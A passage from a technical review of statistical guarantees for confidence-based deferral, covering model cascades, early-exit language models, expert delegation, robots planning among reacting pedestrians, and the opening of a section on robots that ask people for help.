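| 0.8 | 28 (1.4%) | 2.8% | not certified | certified |
| 0.7 | 36 (1.8%) | 29% | not certified | not certified |

An observed error rate of 1.8% at a threshold of 0.7 is weak evidence that the true rate is below 2%, because a cascade with a true error rate of 2% would do at least this well on 29% of calibration sets. A designer who went by the observed rates would still choose 0.7, since 1.8% is below 2%.

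Fixed-sequence testing can run every test at the full 5% level because it stops at the first threshold it fails to certify. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if it certifies the first unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This holds whether or not the risk moves in one direction as the threshold changes.

A bad order can make the test miss acceptable thresholds, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee. Suppose a fourth threshold, 0.6, gave 25 errors because the fast model happened to correct some of the slow model's mistakes. Its p-value would be 0.7%, but fixed-sequence testing would stop at the threshold 0.7 and never reach it. The Bonferroni correction would certify it, because the limit for four candidates is 1.25%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a compromise that starts at several points in the order and divides δ among them.

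Fixed-sequence testing would close the gap in the 2020 cascade without widening any interval. The cascade's bound on the added error is valid at any single threshold, so the algorithm only has to test a preset list of thresholds from strict to permissive and stop at the first one that fails.

The choice of test also affects which thresholds can be certified. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1, requires the observed risk to be at least √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) below the tolerance. With 2,000 images and a δ of 5%, that margin is 2.7 percentage points, which exceeds the 2% tolerance in the example, so the inequality could not certify any threshold. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial calculation when each answer is either right or wrong, and otherwise a bound that tightens when the losses vary little.

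### Early exit from a language model

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally passes each token through all of its layers. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022), the model stops at an earlier layer if it is confident enough about the next token, and otherwise continues to the next layer.

When the model exits early on a token, it copies the last state it computed into the layers it skipped, because later tokens need that token's internal state at every layer. A wrong token can also cause errors in the text that follows, and earlier mistakes can affect more of the text. On tasks with long outputs, the threshold therefore starts strict and relaxes as the text goes on.

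Although the gate decides token by token, the guarantee applies to finished texts. One version limits the average difference between the early-exit text and the full model's text to ξ, on a scale from 0 to 1. It needs no labels because the full model supplies the reference. The other version limits the drop in average quality, judged against human-written texts, to ξ. Schuster and colleagues used fixed-sequence testing from high thresholds to low ones in steps of 0.05, with a δ of 5%. A threshold of 1 amounts to running the full model, which always meets the limit, so the method always has a usable threshold.

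The table gives their results for the first version of the guarantee, using a model with eight such layers. The confidence score is the gap between the two highest token probabilities.

| Task | Tolerated difference | Layers per token | Speed relative to full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.10 | 5.7 | 1.4 times |
| News summaries | 0.25 | 2.6 | 2.6 times |
| English to French | 0.10 | 3.4 | 2.0 times |
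| English to French | 0.25 | 1.8 | 2.8 times |
| Short answers to questions | 0.10 | 1.7 | 1.6 times |
| Short answers to questions | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.9 times |

These savings are in time and not always in computation, because the score requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every layer. For summaries at the stricter tolerance, computing these probabilities more than doubled the number of operations, but the model still ran faster because it can compute the score in parallel with the next layer.

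The gate often continued to later layers when it could have exited. Schuster and colleagues also tested an ideal gate that exits as soon as a layer's top-ranked token matches the final layer's. For summaries, it used only 1.5 layers per token and lost almost no quality, so a better confidence score could save much more computation.

Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, showed that early exits can save a lot even with only 100 calibration examples. They assume that a network's answers get better from one exit to the next on average. The stronger assumption, that every single answer gets better, is false in practice because networks sometimes "overthink": an early layer has the right answer and a later one changes it. They proved that the weaker assumption is enough for the bound of Bates and colleagues and also for a simpler rule, whose guarantee holds on average over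 calibration sets. For right-or-wrong answers, the simpler rule accepts a threshold if

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ξ,

where k is the net number of errors that early exits add on n calibration examples. With 100 examples and a tolerance of 5%, k can be at most 4.

With these settings, the simpler rule used about 61% fewer layers, averaged over four networks for ImageNet. Requiring a guarantee that holds for 90% of calibration sets lowered this reduction to about 46%. The difference shrank with 1,000 examples.

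Jazbec and colleagues also repeated the summary and question-answering experiments, and their bound saved more computation than Learn-then-Test under the same guarantee. They recommend it unless the designer knows that the assumption is false, since early exits make little sense in a network whose later layers are no better. The extra savings come from the bound rather than the assumption. Jazbec and colleagues let the texts that early exits improved offset the texts they made worse, while Schuster and colleagues counted only the texts made worse. The assumption does not explain the savings because, on a fixed list of thresholds, the rule of Bates and colleagues is the same search as fixed-sequence testing. Both start at the strict end and stop at the first failure.

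### When low confidence is the wrong reason to defer

A statistical test limits the harm a poor confidence score can do, but it can't improve the score. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) notes that deferring on low confidence often does as well as more complicated methods, and examines why it works and where it should fail. Let p_s(x) and p_l(x) be the probabilities that the small and the large model are right on input x, and let c be the cost of calling the large model, measured in errors. Calling it pays off only if

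p_l(x) − p_s(x) > c.

A confidence gate depends only on p_s(x). Suppose one photograph is so blurred that both models have a 55% chance of being right. On another, the small model has an 80% chance and the large one 99%. A gate with a threshold of 70% runs the large model on the first photograph, where it is no more accurate, and keeps the small model's answer on the second, where the large model would raise the chance of being right by 19 percentage points. Chow's rule didn't have this problem because a rejection carried the same penalty whatever the character was.

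In *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved that a single threshold on perfectly calibrated confidence is the best rule if the large model's error rate is the same at every level of the small model's confidence. That condition is unlikely to hold exactly, since inputs that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

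Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know Calibration, Cascading, and Cleaning*. They calibrate both models, sort held-out inputs into bins by the small model's confidence, and measure how much more confident the large model is in each bin. The small model then answers in the bins where this difference is smallest, which can avoid calls to the large model where both models usually fail. The method still treats two inputs alike if the small model is equally confident about both, as it might be about a blurred photograph and a sharp one of a rare bird.

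### Predicting the benefit of an expert

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, instead train a model to predict the benefit of each call. Their task is to find high-stakes conversations among those that people have with a language model. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, gives every conversation a score at almost no cost. It can delegate a conversation to an expert, a separate language model with 27 billion parameters. For a conversation x with true label y, they define the delegation value as

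v(x, y) = P_expert(y | x) − P_probe(y | x),

the amount by which the expert gives the true label a higher probability. It runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the expert would make the answer worse. Nobody knows y when the system is in use, so a second probe learns from labelled examples to predict v from the same activations. The system calls the expert if the prediction exceeds a threshold.

Two cases show how this differs from deferring on uncertainty. In the first, the first probe correctly rates a doctor's report on a wrist scan as low-stakes, while the expert wrongly rates it as high-stakes. Ranking by uncertainty sends the report to the expert, but the second probe predicts a value of −0.66, so the report stays with the first probe. In the other case, a user asks how to damage someone's car. The first probe rates the conversation as low-stakes with high confidence, so an uncertainty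 rule does not defer it, but the second probe predicts that the expert would help.

The designer can fix either the share of calls to the expert or the accuracy of the whole system. The share always falls as the threshold rises, but the accuracy can go up or down. To guarantee accuracy, Pona and colleagues therefore order the thresholds by their error on separate data, run fixed-sequence testing in that order, and pick the certified threshold with the fewest expert calls. They required an accuracy of at least 80% with a δ of 10%, and compared this method with one that accepts any threshold whose observed accuracy meets the same requirement. The table gives the results over 500 random splits.

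| | With tests | Without tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with accuracy below 80% on new data | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Trials with a usable threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average share of conversations sent to the expert | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

Without tests, the failure rate is close to one half, as expected of a search that leaves no margin. The 5.6% failure rate with tests is over all trials, including the one third in which the tests certified no threshold and so could not fail. Of the trials that yielded a threshold, 8.5% failed.

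The tests also more than doubled the share of conversations sent to the expert. With about 555 conversations for testing, a threshold passes only if its observed accuracy is at least about 82.3%. More calibration data would bring this figure closer to 80%, so more trials would find a usable threshold and fewer conversations would need the expert. Schuster and colleagues always had a usable threshold because their limit is relative to the full model. With an absolute limit of 80%, there may be no usable threshold, because even the expert alone may not pass the test.

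The guarantee covers average accuracy on datasets in which half of the conversations are high-stakes. If such conversations were rare, a monitor could meet the guarantee without ever raising an alarm, so a designer who cares about missed cases would have to run the tests on the miss rate instead.

Predicting the benefit helped most when the expert was weak. Pona and colleagues replaced the strong expert with a language model of only 1 billion parameters, which did worse on average than the probe on all four datasets. With a budget that allowed calls on up to 35% of conversations, their method was 6.6 percentage points more accurate than sending a fixed share of the most uncertain conversations to the weak expert. With the strong expert, the gain was 2.8 points. When the budget allowed calls on 80% of conversations, their method still called the weak expert on only about 35%, because further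 calls did not improve accuracy on the held-out data. The rank correlation between predicted and true benefit was only 0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one.

### Calibrated language-model cascades

Zhang and colleagues calibrate each model in a cascade separately with temperature scaling. The small model answers if its calibrated confidence is at least as high as the large model's accuracy on the calibration set. Otherwise the large model runs too, and the system combines the two outputs if the calibration data suggest that this helps.

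The experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 26 billion on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Compute was measured in billions of parameters run per question. The large model alone averaged 69.1% accuracy with 26 units of compute, and the small one 67.0% with 8. The cascade reached 70.4% with 21.7, and always running and combining both models reached 70.8% with 34. The cascade avoided about 47% of the calls to the large model, but it used only 16% less compute than the large model alone because every question still needed the small model.

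Adding models to a cascade helps only up to a point. On ImageNet, a cascade of four models used 63% less computation than the largest model alone, while accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.1%. A cascade of seven models used more computation than the cascade of four and had a higher error rate.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that the accuracy of the accepted answers is at least

τ − ε/q,

where τ is the threshold, ε the average calibration error and q the share of inputs the small model answers. With a threshold of 80% and a calibration error of 2%, the accepted answers are at least 76% correct if the small model takes half of the inputs. If it takes only 5%, the bound drops to 40%. The result also needs the true calibration error, which Kumar and colleagues showed no test set can establish for continuous scores. It explains why calibration helps, but unlike the tests it gives the designer no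 guarantee computed from data.

Hao and colleagues measured the effect of calibration on a cascade of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, calibration cut the small model's expected calibration error on new questions from 18.3% to 9.0%. Routing by calibrated confidence beat routing by raw confidence on all five language benchmarks. On ImageNet, the two routing methods did about equally well because the small model was already well calibrated.

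Token probabilities aren't available for some commercial models, so Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, asked small models to state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The models judged whether high-school students had shown that they understood a mathematical idea, on 2,100 decisions that three experts had also made. In the table, ranking is the probability that a correct decision has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Agreement is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the experts beyond chance and is 1 when perfect.

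| Small and large model | Ranking | Sent to large model | Agreement: small, cascade, large | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 7% | 0.783, 0.802, 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 47% | 0.677, 0.763, 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 0.678 | 13% | 0.740, 0.783, 0.810 | 81% |

The small Gemini model gave only three confidence values, all close to 100, so no threshold could pick out enough of its errors. GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident, so its cascade was accurate but sent almost half of the decisions to the expensive model. The Claude cascade looks best, though the small Claude model alone was nearly as good and even cheaper. In all three pairs, the large model matched the experts' decisions more often than the small one did on the deferred cases, so low confidence was a sensible reason to defer here.

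Burleigh chose the thresholds on the same data used to measure the results. This reuse probably made little difference, since cross-validation changed the agreement by less than 0.005. But Burleigh ran no statistical test, and the data are consistent with a true loss of up to 0.039 in the Claude cascade.

### Cascades under corrupted inputs

All the tests in this section assume that new inputs resemble the calibration set. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) measured how accuracy changes when they don't. They trained a small image network to be confident when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong, paired it with a larger network, and fixed the confidence threshold at 0.7. On CIFAR-10, the cascade's accuracy fell from 92.2% on clean images to about 38% under the worst noise. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 74.4% to about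 10%.

The causes differed between the two datasets. On CIFAR-10 the large network often remained useful. Under mild noise it was 84% accurate, compared with 67% for the small one, but the small network's confidence no longer identified which images to defer. Mitra and colleagues estimate that better routing could have recovered about 19 percentage points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100 severe noise left both networks almost useless, so even perfect routing would have helped little.

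Hao and colleagues found a similar decline on ImageNet. They scored routing by the share of the accuracy gap between the small and large models that the cascade closes, averaged over all budgets. Random routing scores 0.5 on this measure. The score fell from 0.80 on clean images to 0.64 with noise, 0.60 with motion blur and 0.54 with fog, each at the most severe level of corruption. They describe these results as well above random, although the score for fog is only 0.04 above it.

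A natural shift did less harm in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with wildlife-camera photographs. When the photographs came from outside the original distribution, the cascade deferred about 59% of them instead of 51%, and it still identified animals better than the large network alone. A calibrated gate can therefore defer more often when inputs are unfamiliar.

In the study by Mitra and colleagues, the gate became less cautious when images gradually degraded over 30 frames, as a camera's might in worsening weather. On CIFAR-10, the share of images sent to the large network fell from 51% to between 34% and 39%, and accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%. The cascade's answers also changed less often from one frame to the next. An operator who monitored only how much computation the cascade used and how often its answers changed would have thought the system was improving.

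## 2022 to 2026: planning among people who react to the robot

Unlike a cascade, which doesn't affect the noise or fog in the images it receives, a robot that moves among people can cause a distribution shift itself, because they may step aside, slow down or hurry past when they see it coming. The first conformal guarantee for a planner among moving people depended on the assumption that the robot causes no such shift. Later papers showed how acting on a calibrated prediction can make the calibration invalid, and proposed several repairs, each with its own assumptions.

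### From prediction errors to safe distances

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, start with any network that predicts where people will walk and with K recorded walks kept out of its training. Let Y_τ be a person's true position at step τ and Ŷ_τ|t the position that the network predicted at step t. On each recorded walk, the prediction error is

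R_τ|t = ‖Y_τ − Ŷ_τ|t‖.

If several people are present, R is the largest of their prediction errors. Ranking the K errors gives a conformal threshold, C_τ|t. The planner accepts only plans that keep the robot at least d + C_τ|t from every predicted position, where d is the required safety distance. As long as each person is within C_τ|t of their predicted position, the robot stays at least d away from all of them.

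The robot has to be safe over a whole run of T steps, so the method divides the tolerated risk ξ equally among the steps. Each radius is the error with rank

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − ξ/T)⌉,

and fails with a probability of at most ξ/T. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of T radii fails is at most ξ. T radii are enough because the robot replans at every step and carries out only the first step of each plan. The radii for later steps shape the plan, but the proof uses only the one-step-ahead predictions.

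Dividing the risk among the steps takes a lot of data. For 20 steps and a total risk of 5%, each radius may fail 0.25% of the time. This requires K to be at least 399, because with fewer walks the rank p exceeds K and the radius is infinite. With 399 walks, each radius equals the largest recorded error for its step. A designer can avoid the division by scoring each walk by its largest error over all steps. A 5% risk then requires at least 19 walks, but the same radius has to cover both easy and difficult steps.

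In a simulation with three pedestrians, Lindemann and colleagues used 2,000 walks to calibrate the radii for predictions up to 20 steps ahead, allowing a 5% risk that any radius would be exceeded. They then checked all 20 predictions made at the start of each of 500 test walks. The error exceeded a radius in two walks, or 0.4%. One likely reason the rate was so low is that the proof adds up the risks at each step as if failures never coincided, whereas a person who is far from the predicted path at one step is usually still far from it at the next.

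### A busy crossing, and robots that freeze

The second test used CARLA, a driving simulator, in which a car had to cross an intersection with four pedestrians. Lindemann and colleagues calibrated on 1,500 recorded runs and tested on 100. The car came closer to a pedestrian than the safety distance allowed in one test run, where up to five such runs were tolerated.

The planner in this test differed from the one in the theorem. The car planned twice a second for 30 seconds, or 60 steps, but Lindemann and colleagues divided the 5% among only 30 steps because calibration data were limited. Over 60 steps, the same argument gives a bound of 10%. They also used the smallest radius they had found for each look-ahead time, and let the planner break the distance rule at a penalty when it could not find a plan that satisfied the rule. One violation in 100 runs is a good result, but at 95% confidence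 it is consistent with a true rate of up to 4.7%.

The penalty was needed because the theorem assumes that the planner finds an acceptable plan at every step. Suppose a person is predicted to walk down the middle of a corridor 4 m wide, and a small robot must stay 0.5 m away. If the radius is more than 1.5 m, the robot cannot pass and stops, although there is probably plenty of room. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Replanning makes it less common because predictions for the near future are more accurate. In CARLA, the planner could not find a plan at the start that covered the full 30 seconds, but it could usually plan five seconds ahead.

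### Better calibrated predictions

Freezing would be rarer if the regions were large only where the predictions were poor. Conformal calibration can enlarge a predictor's regions, but it does not make the predictor better at distinguishing easy cases from hard ones. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, therefore trained the networks themselves to be calibrated. Their networks predict a bell-shaped distribution for each future position. If that distribution is right, the squared distance of the true position from the centre, measured in units of the predicted spread, follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Their training loss penalises departures from the chi-squared distribution as well as errors in the predicted position.

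Researchers trained four kinds of network on four datasets of recorded pedestrians, once with the usual loss and once with their own, and gave the predictions to the same planner in 268 scenes. Their loss improved calibration in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The success rate, meaning the share of scenes in which the robot reached its goal, rose in ten comparisons, fell in five and was unchanged in one, and the average rose from 83% to 86%. The robot's paths became longer in 15 comparisons. In the most striking case, the new loss raised the network's average position error from 1.14 m to 3.25 m, yet the planner's success rate rose from 80% to 91%, presumably because the network no longer underestimated its errors.

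Better calibration helped the planner modestly but not reliably. On one dataset, recorded outside a hotel, it lowered the success rate for three of the four networks. Each dataset had only 44 to 108 scenes, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't test planning among people who react to the robot, because recorded pedestrians can't.

The robot's own movement can also be hard to predict, for instance on ice. In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) calibrate a model of the robot's dynamics separately for different kinds of ground. Their algorithm takes a camera image that another program has labelled by surface type, turns it into a map of the ground ahead, and compresses the map into six numbers. A decision tree then uses these numbers, the robot's speed and its action to sort situations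 into groups with similar prediction errors. Each group gets its own conformal threshold, and the guarantee holds within each group.

They simulated a robot on four maps with normal and slippery ground, using a dynamics model that was correct only for normal ground. The regions were supposed to contain the robot's next position and velocity 90% of the time. In the table, size is relative to the smallest region of the same shape that would reach 90%, and the ranges cover the four maps.

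| Calibration | Coverage, normal ground | Coverage, slippery ground | Size, normal ground | Size, slippery ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 6% | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| One threshold for all ground | 100% | 62–72% | 41–53 | 0.7–0.9 |
| By position on the map | 91% | 93–94% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| By camera image | 91% | 91–94% | 1.0–1.1 | 1.1–1.2 |

The single threshold is right on average but too cautious on normal ground and too lax on slippery ground. Calibrating by position works as well as calibrating by image, but it needs data from the map where the robot will drive, while the image-based method used data only from the other three maps. The image-based method still requires that the robot has driven on similar ground before. Marques and Berenson guarantee only the next step, and for longer plans they chain the one-step regions together without a proof.

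### How acting spoils the calibration

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions do not change how people walk. They argue that this is approximately true of a car that drives conservatively enough not to disturb pedestrians. But planning with the radii changes how the robot drives, so people may respond to it differently than they did to the robot in the recordings.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated agents that predict and avoid one another. They collected the calibration data with a robot that kept no extra distance, then gave the robot the resulting radii. In a test with two agents, the other agent's true position fell outside the radius only 0.3% of the time, against a tolerance of 15%, and the robot took wide detours and sometimes got stuck. In a test with three agents that all used such radii, true positions fell outside 40.4% of the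 time, against a tolerance of 10%. The radii were far too large in the first test and far too small in the second, and nothing in the calibration data would have shown which to expect.

A robot's new policy can cause such a shift even when nobody else is there. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example that amounts to a cart with a wall at position 0. In the model, a command u moves the cart at speed u, but the real controls are reversed, so the cart moves at −(1 + x)u from position x. During calibration the command is always −0.3, so the cart moves away from the wall and every run is safe. The model's error stays below 1.34 in 90% of these runs. A new controller uses 1.34 as its safety margin and commands a speed of at least 0.84 away from the wall, which drives the cart into the wall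 in every run. The margin was correct for the old commands, but the new commands are larger, which makes the model's error larger too.

The planner's search can also spoil the calibration. Suppose a predictor estimates how much room the robot would have on each of ten routes, and for any given route it overstates the room by more than the radius 5% of the time. If these errors are independent, at least one route is overstated by that much in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of cases. When the routes are otherwise equally good, the planner picks the one that appears to have the most room, which in those cases is one of the overstated routes, so the radius fails about 40% of the time instead of 5%.

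This problem arises when the prediction depends on the plan, as it does for a learned model of the robot's dynamics or a network that predicts how people will react to each route. It does not arise for Lindemann's planner as long as people ignore the robot, because the error in a person's predicted position is then the same for all ten routes, and choosing among them can't make it worse. A network that predicts people's reactions could reduce the first problem, but it would expose the planner to the second.

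### Adjusting after every error

One reply is to give up on a fixed calibration set and correct the threshold while the robot runs. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced this approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Let α_t be the miss rate that the threshold aims for at step t, and let err_t be 1 if the true value falls outside the region and 0 otherwise. After each step, the method sets

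α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(ξ − err_t),

where γ is the step size. With a tolerance of 5% and γ = 0.1, a miss lowers α by 0.095, which makes the next region larger, and a hit raises it by 0.005. It takes 19 hits to make up for one miss.

The proof needs no assumption about how the data arise. Adding up the updates shows that the observed miss rate over T steps differs from ξ by exactly |α_{T+1} − α_1|/(γT). This difference shrinks as T grows because α stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When α is below 0, the region is infinite and cannot miss, so α rises. When α is above 1, the region is empty and always misses, so α falls. With the values above and α starting at 5%, the observed miss rate is within about one percentage point of 5% after 1,000 steps, even if people react to the robot or try to fool it.

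But this guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it doesn't protect the robot at any particular moment. A method that repeatedly gave 19 infinite regions and then an empty one would also meet it. More realistically, the misses could all come when someone suddenly changes direction near the robot. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility and election-night vote counts, where a miss is only a bad forecast. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) used it in a planner for a simulated drone avoiding a flying frisbee. This version handles predictions several steps ahead, whose errors become known only after a delay.

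*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the regions and adjusts the decision itself. A number λ sets how boldly the planner acts, for example how much weight it gives to speed over distance from people. After each step, the planner observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and sets

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ξ − ℓ_t),

where η is again a step size. The method assumes that there is a cautious setting, λ_safe, at or below which the loss never exceeds ξ. It follows that λ can't fall below λ_safe − η, and the average loss over T steps is at most

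ξ + (λ_1 − λ_safe + η)/(ηT).

This rule has an advantage over prediction regions because harmless prediction errors do not affect it. If a pedestrian unexpectedly turns away from the robot, adaptive conformal inference counts a miss and enlarges the next region, while this rule changes nothing unless the loss rises. Lekeufack and colleagues applied the rule to robot navigation around people, stock trading and robot manufacturing.

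Both rules also make the robot less cautious after every step that goes well. If the designer counted only collisions as losses, the robot would keep getting less cautious until it collided with something. It is therefore more sensible to count coming too close to a person as a loss, but the bound then covers close approaches, and the designer must judge separately how often these lead to collisions.

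### Recalibrating after every change of policy

A robot that can practise can instead collect new calibration data under its new behaviour. Binny and Dixit do this in rounds. In each round they run the robot with its current radii, record how the others move, and compute new radii q̂ from the errors. They then move the old radii only part of the way,

q_new = (1 − γ)·q_old + γ·q̂,

with γ between 0.8 and 0.9, and repeat until the radii stop changing. At that point the data come from the same behaviour that the radii produce, so the conformal guarantee applies again. They prove that the rounds converge if a small change in the radii always leads to a smaller change in the radii of the next round.

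The table compares this with calibrating once on the same total number of runs. The last column gives the share of 200 test runs that reached the goal in time and without a collision.

| Agents and method | Tolerated misses | Actual misses | Collisions | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, calibrated once | 15% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Two, in rounds | 15% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two, in rounds, predictor retrained | 15% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
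| Three, calibrated once | 10% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three, in rounds | 10% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three, in rounds, predictor retrained | 10% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

Recalibration brought the miss rate close to the tolerance in both settings, and retraining the predictor in each round gave the best results overall. However, Binny and Dixit report that with three agents and no retraining, the radii began to change again in further rounds. The condition for convergence evidently does not always hold, and the guarantee does not cover the rounds before convergence.

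Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, wanted every round to be safe. They assume a limit on how strongly people react: if no command in the robot's plan changes by more than Δ, no person's position changes by more than β·Δ. A radius q measured under the old plan then remains valid for the new plan if the robot enlarges it to

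r_new = q + β·Δ.

For example, if β is 0.5 m for every 1 m/s of change in the robot's speed, a plan that differs by up to 0.4 m/s adds 0.2 m to the radius.

There is a circle in this rule, because the new plan depends on the new radius and the new radius on how much the plan changes. One way out is to search for the smallest radius that satisfies the rule. The other is to assume that the plan changes at most in proportion to the radius. With this assumption, a change of 1 m in the radius can shift people's positions by at most κ metres, and if the measured radius q is smaller than the current r, the rule becomes

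r_new = (q + κ·r)/(1 + κ).

In a test with six simulated quadcopters, κ was 0.6 and the planner started with a very cautious radius of 8 m. The measured errors required a radius of only 1.31 m, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. By the fifth round, the radius had shrunk to about 1 m.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the added term, β·Δ, in a simulation where a pedestrian moved away from a car but the predictor ignored this reaction. When they recalibrated in each round without the term, almost none of the pedestrian's walks stayed within the radius in the early rounds, because the car drove closer than it had when they measured the errors. With the term, the share stayed at the intended 90% while the radius shrank. The quadcopter test is less informative because none of the methods had a collision, even those without the term. The other quadcopters had learned to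 avoid collisions themselves.

This guarantee requires a starting radius already known to be safe, and the designer must run every new plan many times (1,000 in the car simulation). It still allows failures in up to 10% of the runs. Each update also has a 5% chance of producing a radius that is too small, and over 20 rounds these chances could add up to 100%. The proof that the radii converge requires κ to be below 1/3. The quadcopter test did not meet this condition, but its radii settled anyway.

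The biggest difficulty is setting β, since nobody knows exactly how strongly people react to a robot. The 2026 paper with the cart example extends the same rule to controllers that correct a robot's commands at every moment, but the corresponding constant grows exponentially with the length of the run, so the margin can become very large. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the constant from data instead, which adds another way for the guarantee to fail.

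### Reweighting data from a safe policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, reuse data from an earlier, safe policy π₀ instead of collecting new data for each candidate policy. They do not know how the world will respond to an action, but they know how often each policy would choose it. If the new policy π chooses an action three times as often as π₀ does, each recorded loss after that action counts three times in the estimate of π's risk.

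The method mixes the two policies by capping this ratio. The mixed policy chooses action a in situation x with a probability proportional to

min(π(a | x), β·π₀(a | x)),

where β is now the cap. A very low cap gives the safe policy and a very high one gives the new policy. The algorithm raises β step by step and stops before the first value at which the reweighted risk exceeds the tolerance. The estimate includes one imaginary further case with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight, as a precaution for the case still to come.

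Suppose a delivery robot has passed people on the left in 900 runs, with 9 collisions (1%), and on the right in 100 runs, with 8 collisions (8%). A new policy would save time by passing on the right 90% of the time. Its estimated risk is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 8% = 7.3%, above the 5% tolerance. Without the imaginary case as a precaution, the robot could pass on the right in up to 57% of runs, since 0.43 × 1% + 0.57 × 8% is about 5%. Including the imaginary case lowers this limit to about 50%. The robot would keep using the safe policy even if that policy failed the check. The method therefore works as a confidence gate for whole policies, with the safe policy as the fallback.

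Because the weighting uses what happened after each action, it includes people's reactions to that action. It assumes that people will keep reacting the same way in the same situation. This assumption could fail if pedestrians learned over several weeks that the robot always yields and began to step out in front of it.

The search over caps raises the problem of selection again. Prinster and colleagues account for it in their theorem, which bounds the expected loss by

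ξ + max(ξ, B − ξ)·ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much, in relative terms, the chosen cap changes when one calibration example is replaced by another. With ξ = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 6.9%. More data should usually make the cap more stable and bring the bound closer to 5%.

None of the experiments involved robot planning. In one, a language model proposed sequences in a synthetic task modelled on the design of biological molecules, and the loss was 1 if a sequence was infeasible. The method kept the share of infeasible proposals near the chosen tolerance, while without it the share soon rose above 80%. Tolerances somewhat above 60% led to slightly better sequences than having no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

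Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, describe two limitations of this method. Its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, and it requires exact weights. After several updates, the exact weights are infeasible to compute. The data then come from a series of policies that each depended on earlier results, so the weights require a sum over all possible orders of the data. Guo, Prinster and colleagues instead approximate the weights and estimate the most that the data could understate any candidate's risk. Because this margin covers every candidate, the designer may choose any that passes with the margin added to its estimated risk. The resulting bound holds with high probability, but only asymptotically, as the number of rounds grows.

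The weights may be the main obstacle for a robot among people. The ratio of the two policies' action probabilities is useful only if the safe policy sometimes takes the actions that the new one prefers, but most planners always pick the plan they rate best. The ratios also multiply over a run. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the safe one to take each of 20 actions, the run gets a weight of about 3,300, and a single recorded run could determine the whole estimate.

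## 2023 to 2026: robots run by language models that act, ask or stop

Planners that steer robots among pedestrians treat people mainly as obstacles. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language can also fall back on asking people what they meant. But one that asks about everything is useless, so the gate has to limit the robot's questions to cases where the answer matters.

### KnowNo and the two bowls

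In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built such a gate, called KnowNo, for robots that use a language model to choose their next step. In their main example, a person tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has two bowls, one plastic and one metal. The metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

The probability that a language model assigns to a whole sentence is a poor score for a plan, because it depends heavily on the sentence's length. KnowNo therefore turns the decision into a multiple-choice question:

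1. The model receives a text that lists the objects in view and the instruction. It writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and KnowNo adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then has to name the right option, and the probabilities of the five letters serve as scores.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose score reaches a conformal threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person picks one of the remaining options, or halts the robot if the right one is missing.

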